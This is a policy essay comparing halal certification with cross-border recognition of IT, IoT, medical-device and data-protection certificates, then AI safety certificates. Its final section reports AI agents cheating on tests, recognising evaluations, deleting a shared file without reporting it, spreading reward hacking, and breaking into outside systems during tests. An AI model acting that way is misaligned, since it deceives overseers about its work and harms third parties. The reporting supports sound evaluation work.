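### Pig traces in Indonesian sweets

In April 2025 Indonesia's halal agency, BPJPH, and the country's food and drug regulator, BPOM, announced that laboratories had found traces of pig in nine processed foods, most of them marshmallows. Seven of the nine had halal certificates. The certified products came from manufacturers in China, the Philippines and Indonesia, and BPJPH ordered shops to withdraw them.

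The laboratories tested for pig DNA and for peptides (short pieces of protein) found only in pigs. Marshmallows usually contain gelatine. The acid and heat that turn skin or bone into gelatine also break up DNA, so a DNA test can miss pork gelatine that a peptide test would find.

A positive result does little to show who was at fault. The manufacturer may have switched to cheaper gelatine after its audit, or a supplier may have sold pork gelatine as beef. A factory may have failed to clean shared equipment, or the original auditor may have accepted poor paperwork. Investigators need purchase records and retained samples from each batch to distinguish these causes. The announcement also did not establish how long the sweets had been on sale, so nobody outside the investigation can tell how quickly the system caught the problem.

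Still, this was the easiest of the four failures to detect. The testers needed only a packet from a shop, and all the main halal standards forbid pork, so there was no religious dispute over what a positive result meant. Testing the packet could not have shown whether a cow had been stunned or who had recited the prayer.

### Whether competition lowers standards

Critics of private certification often object that certifiers who compete for clients will become lenient. This objection combines two problems, one of which arises even if no certifier lowers its standards.

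Suppose a factory conceals that its sweets contain pork gelatine, and each certifier has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing them. If the factory can apply to ten certifiers, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The factory therefore has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one certificate.

Letting producers try several certifiers would noticeably raise shoppers' risk of buying pork. Suppose 100 products apply for certification. Ten contain hidden pork, and the other 90 always pass. If each product gets one attempt and a bad one has a 5% chance of passing, about one in 180 certified products contains pork. If the bad products can try all ten certifiers, four of them pass on average, and about one in 23 certified products contains pork.

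The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Certifiers available | Chance that the bad product gets a certificate |
|---|---|
| One, which wrongly passes 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Ten, each wrongly passing 5 percent, independently | 40 percent |
| Ten that always make the same mistakes, for instance because they rely on one laboratory | 5 percent |
| Ten, each wrongly passing 0.5 percent, independently | 5 percent |
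| Nine that wrongly pass 1 percent and one that passes 40 percent | 45 percent |

Few companies would apply to ten certifiers, since each application takes time and money. The last row is more realistic. The average error rate is still about 5 percent, but a dishonest company that knows which certifier is lenient can apply there first and succeed 40 percent of the time. An authority that approves certifiers should therefore worry more about the worst one on its list than about the average. An Australian food exporter to Indonesia, for instance, can choose among 14 certifiers.

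Certifiers may also lower their standards to win business. The law professor Timothy Lytton gives two American examples in an article for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Credit rating agencies gave good ratings to mortgage-backed securities that proved worthless in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. A private food-safety auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people.

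None of the four halal cases is a clear example of either problem. In the Midamar case, the certifier belonged to the seller, and the Malaysian smugglers allegedly bypassed certifiers altogether. The public findings on the Indonesian sweets do not show that any manufacturer had tried several certifiers. In Egypt, the harm came from removing competition. The lack of a clear example is only weak evidence that certifier-shopping is rare, because companies that were refused and certifiers that were too lenient have little reason to publicise it.

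### Why rivalry seems to have improved kosher certification

American kosher food has a history of fraud at least as bad as anything in the halal trade. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40 percent of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not, and industry and consumer groups put the share between 50 and 65 percent. By the late 1930s the city and state had 16 full-time inspectors between them for 18,000 kosher food businesses.

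Private kosher certifiers did better, according to *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014). Individual rabbis had supplemented their small salaries by certifying products for companies that paid them directly. The Orthodox Union marketed itself as an alternative under Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg, who took over its certification service in 1950. Its inspectors earned fixed salaries whether or not a product passed, and its symbol distinguished the products it certified from those with a generic "K". It certified 184 products in 1945 and more than 2,500 by 1970. Rivals copied its methods, and agencies began to train their inspectors in food chemistry as well as Jewish law.

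Lytton names five features of the market that made this rivalry work:

- **Demand.** Enough shoppers look for kosher certification that manufacturers will pay for a reliable one.
- **Competition over reputation.** Agencies win clients by being known as reliable, so they publish alerts about their own mistakes.
- **Dependence on one another.** An agency that certifies ice cream relies on whichever agency certified the vanilla extract. If the extract is not kosher, neither is the ice cream, so agencies check one another's work.
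- **Concentration.** The five largest of more than 300 agencies have over 80 percent of the market, which makes it easier to agree on standards and shun bad certifiers.
- **Vigilant consumers.** Only about 8 percent of people who buy kosher food for being kosher are religious Jews, but they read labels closely and report anything suspicious.

He adds two social conditions. Many inspectors believe that causing another Jew to eat non-kosher food is a grave sin, and the rabbis who run the agencies know one another and live among their customers.

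The figures on errors in kosher certification are encouraging but incomplete. The Orthodox Union certifies about half a million products a year, investigates about 500 questionable uses of its symbol and takes action in about 50, or one product in 10,000. Those figures come from the agency itself and leave out any mistake nobody reported. New York State has more independent figures. Its inspectors made more than 3,700 visits to nearly 900 kosher factories between 2005 and 2010, found four violations and issued 16 warnings. Budget cuts removed ten of the state's 11 inspectors in 2011, which ended that source of evidence.

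A harder problem is that the early figures cover meat and the later ones cover factory-made food. Lytton himself points out that this difference matters a lot. Kosher meat is expensive because it needs a trained slaughterer and supervision from slaughter to sale, so a butcher who substitutes ordinary meat saves a lot on every piece. A biscuit factory may need a visit only once a week or once a year, which adds almost nothing to the cost of each packet. Fraud might have fallen simply because it became less profitable. Rivalry over reputation probably helped, but we can't tell how much by comparing meat in 1925 with factory-made food in 2010.

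That distinction makes the kosher example less reassuring for halal. The Egyptian, Midamar and Malaysian cases all involved meat, where cheating is most profitable. The Indonesian sweets resemble the products that kosher agencies supervise well. A certifier of such sweets could protect itself as those agencies do, by checking who had certified the gelatine.

International recognition also makes certifiers compete less on reputation. Once a government has approved two certifiers for the same product, their certificates are equally valid at the border. An exporter that cares only about getting through customs will choose whichever certifier is cheaper or less demanding. The shoppers who might punish a careless certifier live in another country and may never have heard of it. Indonesia lets a foreign certifier add its own logo beside the official one, which gives shoppers something to recognise,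 but most probably look for the official label.

An authority can reduce some of these problems. It could publish the errors it finds under each certifier's name, so that certifiers with poor records lose clients. It could require certifiers to charge the same whether a product passes or fails, as the American testing company UL did for its fire-safety tests in the early twentieth century. It could also require certifiers to report refusals to a shared register. If one refusal barred the factory in the earlier example from applying elsewhere until it had changed its recipe, its chance of getting a certificate would fall from 40 percent back to 5 percent, however many certifiers there were. Honest companies would need a right of appeal, because otherwise one certifier's wrongful refusal could keep a good product off the whole market.

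## What happened when countries recognised certificates for other technologies?

Governments have also recognised foreign certificates for secure IT products, smart home devices, medical device factories and the handling of personal data. They limited this recognition where national security or their own legal duties were at stake, and a court twice ended it for personal data. Fraud by certifiers, which did so much damage in the halal trade, was not the reason for any of these limits.

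| Arrangement | What partners recognise | What they hold back | What limited or ended the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, since 2000 | Security evaluations of IT products | Deeper evaluations, and products for classified information | A lower ceiling from 2014; two countries stopped issuing certificates |
| Singapore's label agreements, since 2021 | Cybersecurity labels for consumer devices, level by level | Use of the resulting label in a third country | Differences in how strictly each scheme tests |
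| Medical Device Single Audit Program, since 2014 | One audit of a manufacturer's quality system | Approval of the device, and some inspections | Regulators kept their own decisions from the start |
| EU decisions on US data protection, since 2000 | American protection of Europeans' personal data | The power to suspend or repeal the decision | The EU's highest court annulled two of the three |

### Security evaluations of IT products

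The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The manufacturer states what its product protects and against which threats. A laboratory checks the claim, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

Evaluations come in seven levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme stresses that a higher level means more extensive checking but not necessarily better security. At EAL 2, evaluators work mainly from design documents and tests. From EAL 4, they also look at source code.

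The first worldwide recognition arrangement, whose text is on the Common Criteria portal, covered EAL 1 to EAL 4. The version that replaced it in September 2014 stops at EAL 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's information security office (BSI). Members also recognise evaluations of how a developer handles reported flaws, and certificates based on a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements that experts from several countries write together for one type of product.

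After 14 years, members recognised less than they had at the beginning, though not necessarily because they had come to distrust one another's laboratories. Two firewalls could both hold EAL 4 certificates even though their manufacturers had claimed protection against different threats, so a foreign buyer could learn little from the level alone. A shared profile, by contrast, fixes what the laboratory has to test. A smaller group of European governments did recognise one another's certificates at higher levels, notably for smart cards, which suggests that such recognition requires closer ties between countries.

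Countries also limit recognition to protect national security. Article 3 of the original arrangement allows a member to refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with the member's laws, with specific mention of products that protect classified information. A defence ministry that buys encryption equipment for secret documents can therefore insist on its own evaluation.

Within these limits, the arrangement has attracted some countries that agree on little else. It had 36 members by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Half issue certificates and half only accept them. India is an issuer, and Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists the defence ministry as Pakistan's contact, so on paper that ministry recognises Indian certificates. Israel, Turkey and Qatar also belong, but China and Russia do not. Hostile governments can accept the same finding about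 whether a firewall keeps intruders out, at least when they aren't using the firewall to guard secrets from each other.

The members have had more trouble with the fact that software changes. A certificate covers a particular version, so a security update leaves customers with a product that no laboratory has examined, unless the manufacturer has the changes reviewed. In 2017 the members decided to limit how long they would list a certificate as current. Since June 2019, certificates have moved to an archive after five years, which is still a long time for a product that may need a patch every month.

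Britain stopped issuing certificates in October 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre argued that security also depends on good design, awareness of threats and quick responses, and that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant. It also cited limited demand from British buyers and developers. New Zealand gave up its role as an issuer in 2021 so that its status would match the work it was putting in. Neither country complained about foreign certificates, and both still accept them. A country can cheaply accept certificates without issuing any as long as others fund the expertise, but the arrangement would be worthless if every issuer did the same.

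The savings are hard to estimate. One certificate could in theory replace evaluations in 18 issuing countries, but few manufacturers would have paid for all 18, so the actual savings must be much smaller.

### Labels for smart home devices

Singapore rates cameras, alarms, smart speakers and similar devices on four levels, which Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* sets out:

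1. The device avoids common mistakes, such as default passwords, and the manufacturer provides security updates and a way to report flaws.
2. It meets all the mandatory requirements of a European standard for consumer devices, ETSI EN 303 645.
3. The manufacturer follows secure development practices, and a laboratory scans the software for known critical weaknesses and malware.
4. A laboratory tries to break in.

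Under Singapore's scheme, a device must pass each level before it can move to the next. Other countries' schemes have different levels or none, so Singapore and each partner agreed on which levels correspond.

| Partner | Date | What the partner's scheme counts for in Singapore | Singapore label needed in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | October 2021 | Level 3 | Level 3 or above |
| Germany | October 2022, with a new agreement in October 2024 | Level 2 | Level 2 or above |
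| South Korea | October 2024 | Level 3, for Korea's "Basic" level or above | Level 3 or above |
| United Kingdom | From January 2026 | Level 1 | Any level |

Finland was the first country to agree with Singapore on mutual recognition of IoT security labels, and a manufacturer can obtain both countries' labels with a single application (Rogerson, 2021, *Finland and Singapore share IoT security labels*). Japan became Singapore's fifth partner in 2026 (Digital Watch, *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels*).

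Singapore matches foreign labels to its own levels according to how much each scheme checks. Germany's label relies largely on the manufacturer's own declaration, and Singapore treats it as equal to its own highest level that doesn't require laboratory tests. South Korea requires outside laboratory tests at all three of its levels, according to Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*. Singapore still doesn't treat the lowest of these, "Lite", as equal to its Level 3, evidently because the laboratory checks for less.

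Britain and Singapore recognise each other's schemes on unequal terms. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*, any device with a Singaporean label counts as meeting Britain's product security law, while a device that meets the British law gets only a simplified application for Singapore's lowest level. The difference is reasonable because the British law does not require an outside test and sets only a few basic duties, and even Singapore's lowest level has similar requirements.

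Singapore keeps some control in each case. A manufacturer with a foreign label must still apply for the Singaporean one, according to GoBusiness' *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT through Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*. The agency also asks for supplementary evidence on some home gateways, which connect a household's other devices to the internet. Recognition does not carry over to a third country here either, so a company that used its Finnish label to get Singapore's cannot use the Singaporean label to apply for Germany's.

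The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore promises lower testing costs and shorter testing times in *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany* (2024), but it doesn't appear to have published figures. A camera with a Korean Basic certificate doesn't need a second round of laboratory checks for Level 3, but it still needs the break-in test for Level 4.

Singapore reached these five agreements in about five years, much faster than most halal authorities have reached theirs. The partners started from the same technical base, the European standard, and nobody disputes that a baby monitor should keep strangers from watching. The stakes are also low, because the label is voluntary for most devices in Singapore. There appears to be no public case of a recognised label failing badly, so nobody knows how the partners would handle one.

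### One audit for several medical regulators

A company that sells insulin pumps in five countries may have to show five regulators that its factory is well run. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), one audit can serve all of them. The program's full members are the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. An international forum of regulators began the work in 2012, and a pilot ran from 2014 to 2016, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*.

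The company hires an auditing organisation that the regulators have approved. The auditors check the factory against ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical devices, and against each country's own rules. DNV's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists these rules. The regulators use the same report but make their own decisions. For example, Brazil could act on a breach of a purely Brazilian rule, and the other four regulators could ignore it.

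This design let the regulators share audits long before they had common rules. The United States built ISO 13485 into its own quality regulation only on 2 February 2026, nine years after the pilot ended. Countries may not need to harmonise their rules before they cooperate, provided auditors can check all the rules in one visit and no country forbids what another requires.

The regulators gave up fairly little. The FDA says it "may" accept these audits in place of its routine inspections, and it still sends its own inspectors to check whether electronic products meet American radiation rules. The audit covers the company's procedures, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does, so each country still decides separately whether to allow the pump on the market.

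Levy, Pilgrim and Loh (2026) report in *MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil* that 7,357 facilities were participating in June 2025, up 4.2 percent from 7,060 a year earlier. This growth is weak evidence that the audit saves manufacturers money, because Canada requires it for all but its lowest-risk class of devices. A company that sells only in Canada gains nothing from the programme's Japanese and Brazilian parts. Companies that sell in all five countries presumably gain the most, but figures on time or money saved are lacking here too.

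*Call to manufacturers* (2026), from the industry association MedTech Europe, reports that Britain and South Korea have expressed interest in full membership in the audit programme, and that several regulators are exploring audits that would also cover their own rules. The EU has so far only observed.

Indonesia may have to accept the audits without joining the programme. Its February 2026 trade agreement with the United States, which also contains the halal exemptions, requires it to recognise the audits and forbids it to add its own requirements. The text that WTI reproduces also requires Indonesia to accept FDA approval of an American-made device as sufficient evidence that the device meets Indonesian requirements. If the agreement enters into force, Indonesia will have less discretion over these audits than the countries that run the programme, and no vote on how it works.

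### Europe's decisions on American data protection

EU law generally forbids companies to send personal data to a country that doesn't protect it adequately. The European Commission can lift the restriction for a country by deciding that its protection is good enough. This "adequacy decision" is a finding of equivalence, so it goes further than most halal recognition.

For the United States, the decisions have covered companies that join a programme. Each company certifies to the US Department of Commerce that it follows a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can punish it for breaking that promise. This self-certification counts in Europe only while the European Commission's finding about American law stands.

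**Safe Harbour**, the first programme, began in 2000. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook's transfers. The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which declared the Commission's decision invalid on 6 October 2015. Its *Judgment in Case C-362/14* (2015) also held that national authorities may examine a complaint about transfers even when the Commission has found a country adequate, though only the court can strike down that finding.

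**Privacy Shield** replaced Safe Harbor in 2016. More than 5,000 American companies relied on it when the EU's top court annulled it on 16 July 2020, according to ACLU's *Top European Court Invalidates U.S.–E.U. Data-Transfer Agreement* (2020). The court struck down both programmes because American surveillance did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). Europeans had no adequate way to challenge the National Security Agency's collection of their data.

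A company could have kept every promise it made under Privacy Shield and still have lost the benefit immediately. The problem was American surveillance law, which neither companies nor auditors could fix. More evidence would not have settled the matter either, because Europe and the United States both protect privacy and both spy, but disagree about how far national security justifies collecting foreigners' data and who should be able to stop it.

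The Commission had twice been satisfied, and it had strong commercial reasons to be. The court overruled it because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights limits what the Commission may accept, regardless of what its negotiators have agreed. A trading partner that deals only with the government may therefore overestimate how secure its recognition is.

Companies could still use standard contractual clauses, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-311/18* (2020) upheld. In these clauses, the foreign recipient promises the European sender to protect the data. The sender then has to check whether local law allows the recipient to keep that promise, so each company takes on part of the assessment that the Commission had done for everyone.

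### The third attempt

The current programme, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, started in July 2023. To meet the court's objections, President Biden had issued an executive order limiting surveillance, and his administration had set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. This body is part of the US Department of Justice, not the judiciary.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework. He lost on 3 September 2025. The court required American protection to be "substantially equivalent" to Europe's, but not identical, according to Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers* (2025). It accepted that agencies may collect data in bulk without prior permission if a court can review the collection afterwards (Frankfurt Kurnit, *EU General Court Upholds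 EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*).

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The four grounds, listed in Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), are these:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent.
- An executive order is not a law, so the review court isn't a tribunal established by law.
- Bulk collection needs permission from a judge or other authority beforehand.
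- The US president can secretly add to the purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk.

A second threat came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. Schrems's organisation noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and called for an orderly withdrawal (noyb, *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*). Schrems soon announced another lawsuit (Rath 2026, *Datentransfers in die USA*). In July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, asked the Commission to review the framework.

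American and European officials say the Data Privacy Framework is sound. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) quotes Alex Greenstein, the American official in charge, who sees no practical effect from the ruling because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling concerns the commercial side of the framework more than government access to data.

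Klingvall's distinction matters because government access brought down the first two programmes. Greenstein's answer is weaker because he defends the FTC's powers, while the critics are questioning its independence. EU data protection law requires the Commission to consider whether a foreign country has an independent supervisory authority, and an agency can keep all its powers and still hesitate to use them against a company the president favours. Noyb overstates when it says the whole structure has "collapsed", because only the Commission or the EU's courts can end the decision, and neither has done so.

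As of 19 November 2026 the framework was still in force, with more than 3,700 participants. The Court of Justice had not ruled on Latombe's appeal, Schrems had not yet filed his case, and the Commission described its review as an "ongoing assessment". The Commission must suspend, amend or repeal the decision if changes in American law make that necessary, according to the General Court's ruling, quoted in IAPP's *European General Court dismisses Latombe challenge, upholds EU-US Data Privacy Framework*. If the framework ends, its participants will have to go back to contractual clauses, as the members of Privacy Shield did in 2020. Negotiating a replacement took three years that time.

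## Where does the comparison between halal and AI certificates break down?

The comparison with halal is weakest on two points. A developer can alter an AI system the day after a certifier tests it, and a dangerous system can harm people in countries that never accepted its certificate. The fields are more alike than they look in what laboratories can measure and in having no authority that everyone obeys. AI should be the easier case in some ways, partly because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

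### What a test can show

Halal and AI safety certificates both depend partly on things a laboratory can check and partly on things someone has to witness. For halal, these include pig DNA and the slaughterer's prayer, respectively. The table pairs some claims about AI with their nearest halal equivalents.

| Claim about an AI system | How an assessor could check it | Nearest halal claim |
|---|---|---|
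| On a given set of CVs, it rejects qualified women no more often than qualified men | Run the test | A sweet contains no pig DNA |
| The developer had the right to use its training data | Examine the records, and perhaps the data | The beef came from an approved plant |
| A trained person reviews every rejection | Visit the employer and watch | A Muslim checker verifies the stunning |
| It will not help anyone make a weapon | Try many attacks, though no number of them is conclusive | None |

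The claim about weapons has no halal counterpart because it is a prediction. A halal certificate for meat describes how an animal died, which cannot change. A safety certificate for a model is useful only if the model keeps behaving well in situations nobody has tested.

Testing supports such predictions only up to a point. If a model does something dangerous once in every 100 tasks, its chance of getting through 300 test tasks without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so 300 clean runs are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1 percent. But the same test would probably miss a failure rate of one in 10,000, and if customers gave the model a million tasks a day, about 100 of them would then fail. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the customers' tasks.

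*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods from aviation and nuclear power do not transfer easily to AI. Aircraft engineers build to a detailed specification, while AI developers discover much of what a model can do after training it. Assessors often have no agreed right answer to score a model against, so they argue that it does no worse than whatever it replaces. That kind of argument is hard to apply in another country. Kenya could learn little from a British finding that a benefits chatbot makes no more mistakes than British officials, because Kenyan officials may make fewer.

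Even a plain score can mislead if the model cheated. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. The cheating included looking up published solutions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses another AI model to search its test records for cheating, and treats the results as a lower bound because the search can miss cases. The American standards institute NIST gives a similar warning about its own search. Asking the model afterwards is a poor substitute for searching the records. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (The Next Web) reports that all five models in one set of AISI tests cheated, and that they called it wrong less than half the time. So AI tests need supervision, much as slaughter lines do.

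Models can also recognise when they are being tested, and OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra in its November 2026 system card, the safety report it published with the model. Good results can therefore have more than one explanation. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

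Slaughterhouse managers also behave better when they expect an auditor. A halal authority can send one unannounced, and an AI assessor can study records of real use if the developer provides them. AI testers also have an advantage over halal auditors, because they can run the same version of a model thousands of times and keep a complete record of every run, while a slaughter cannot be repeated.

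### Why a mark has to name a version

A company can replace the model behind an online service overnight and keep the product's name, whereas the contents of a halal packet stay the same once it leaves the factory. Later packets may differ, since a sweet factory can switch to cheaper gelatine after its audit. The holder of an AI certificate may not be the one who changes the model. Lee and colleagues point out that many companies build on another firm's model and cannot freeze the version that a certifier assessed.

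The security startup Gray Swan gave a good illustration at the start of December 2026, when it launched a public record of its own safety tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a store of files shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios, repeating each variant five times. These are eight of the results:

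| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A buyer who saw a safety mark on "Google Gemini" could be getting a model that cheated in 8 percent of runs or one that cheated in nearly 63 percent. A mark on "Gemini 4" would be only somewhat better, because Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon, even though Gray Swan dates their releases six days apart.

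A newer model can behave worse than older ones. AISI ran GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity tests before OpenAI released it and found that it attacked forbidden targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). A certificate for either earlier model would have been a poor guide to Astra's behavior. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result describes the model alone, not the product that customers use. A certificate would have to state whether the assessor examined the model or the product.

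Gray Swan's figures are less precise than they appear in the table. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal reports a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the test could not establish whether the model met a limit of 5 percent if a country set one. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, so a country that cared most about this kind of hijacking might prefer a model that another country had rejected for cheating.

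Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of the models' training data. As a result, a foreign authority cannot judge for itself whether everything Gray Swan counted as cheating was cheating.

A model's behavior also depends on the customer's instructions, so certifying the exact version is not enough. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and threatened automatic failure, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though it rose for four models. A certifier who tested a model with strict instructions could not vouch for the model's behavior under a customer's looser ones.

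A model's behaviour also depends on the other agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When they saw that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The nearest halal equivalent is contamination on a shared production line. Halal auditors deal with that by making factories keep products apart, but companies put agents in teams so that the agents can share work.

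A certifier can still issue an AI certificate by naming the version, instructions and tools it tested, but the certificate would cover only that combination. A recognising authority would have to check that the system on sale in its territory is the one certified. Indonesia's abandoned inspection rule dealt with the same question for containers of food, but an AI system can change while it is on sale.

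### How independent the assessors are

Halal certifiers are usually paid by the companies they assess, and one of the American certifiers described earlier belonged to the meat seller. Assessors of advanced AI depend on developers for access as well as fees. A slaughterhouse that turned auditors away would lose its export market, but a developer can usually turn away an outside assessor without losing anything, because few laws require it to let one in.

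In October 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the company was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

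The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, which counts in its favour. But when a developer holds a veto, readers see only the reviews it allows, so an absence of damning reviews would prove little.

Anthropic changed its terms in the middle of that month. According to a Japanese report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), it gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, provided company hardware and a workspace, and gave up its veto. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside assessors, including METR. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI says that the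 assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but that it can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay would do more harm here than in the halal trade because the developer might replace the model before the report came out.

METR's staff soon used the new access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is plausible but also convenient. Outsiders could check less of METR's reasoning than in October, even though its staff had seen far more.

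Anthropic published the verdict but redacted much of the technical evidence. This complicates international recognition because foreign authorities can use that evidence more easily than the verdict.

The details missing from a public report can matter. Anthropic's public report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version called it "plausible" that the factor exceeded two overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A foreign regulator that had read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

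Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself. That would remove one source of pressure, but Faisal notes that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers.

### Who suffers when a certificate is wrong

A false halal label mainly wrongs the people who buy the food. If Indonesia accepts a careless certifier, Muslims in Jakarta may eat pork gelatine, but the mistake does not affect what people eat in Nigeria or Peru. Each country can therefore choose its own certifiers and bear the consequences itself.

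Advanced AI can affect people who never chose to use it. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Public vs Private Bodies* that its developers may severely harm "unconsenting third parties". Several incidents have since shown that this can happen, at least on a small scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, after a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. In AISI's tests, where internet access was deliberate, Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's president, Painter (2026), discussed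 that attack and wider patterns across the industry in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*.

The victims in these cases had not bought the model or accepted a certificate for it. All the incidents happened during testing, so a check at the point of sale would have come too late. The victims also depended on the developer to find out what had happened. Anthropic's first search of its records missed an incident from January 2026, which the company did not find until August.

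A country can keep chicken out by refusing its halal certificate, but refusing an AI model's certificate only keeps the product off the country's own market and does not stop someone abroad from using the model to attack its hospitals. Each government therefore has a stake in how other governments certify models, even models that no one sells in its territory. The certifying country has too little reason to be strict. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so if a model certified there helped someone start a pandemic, most of the victims would probably live elsewhere, while much of the profit from the model would stay in America.

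This makes it riskier to rely on a foreign certifier's verdict, but it also weakens the case for each country acting alone, since domestic rules by themselves cannot keep the danger out.

The argument applies to powerful general-purpose models and agents much more than to the AI that most certificates cover. A biased hiring tool harms applicants where employers use it. Unlike halal shoppers, those applicants do not buy the certified product. A Muslim shopper can avoid a brand after a scandal, but an applicant cannot choose which software screens her CV and may never learn that it treated her unfairly. Consumer vigilance, which helped keep kosher certifiers honest, would put much less pressure on certifiers of such tools.

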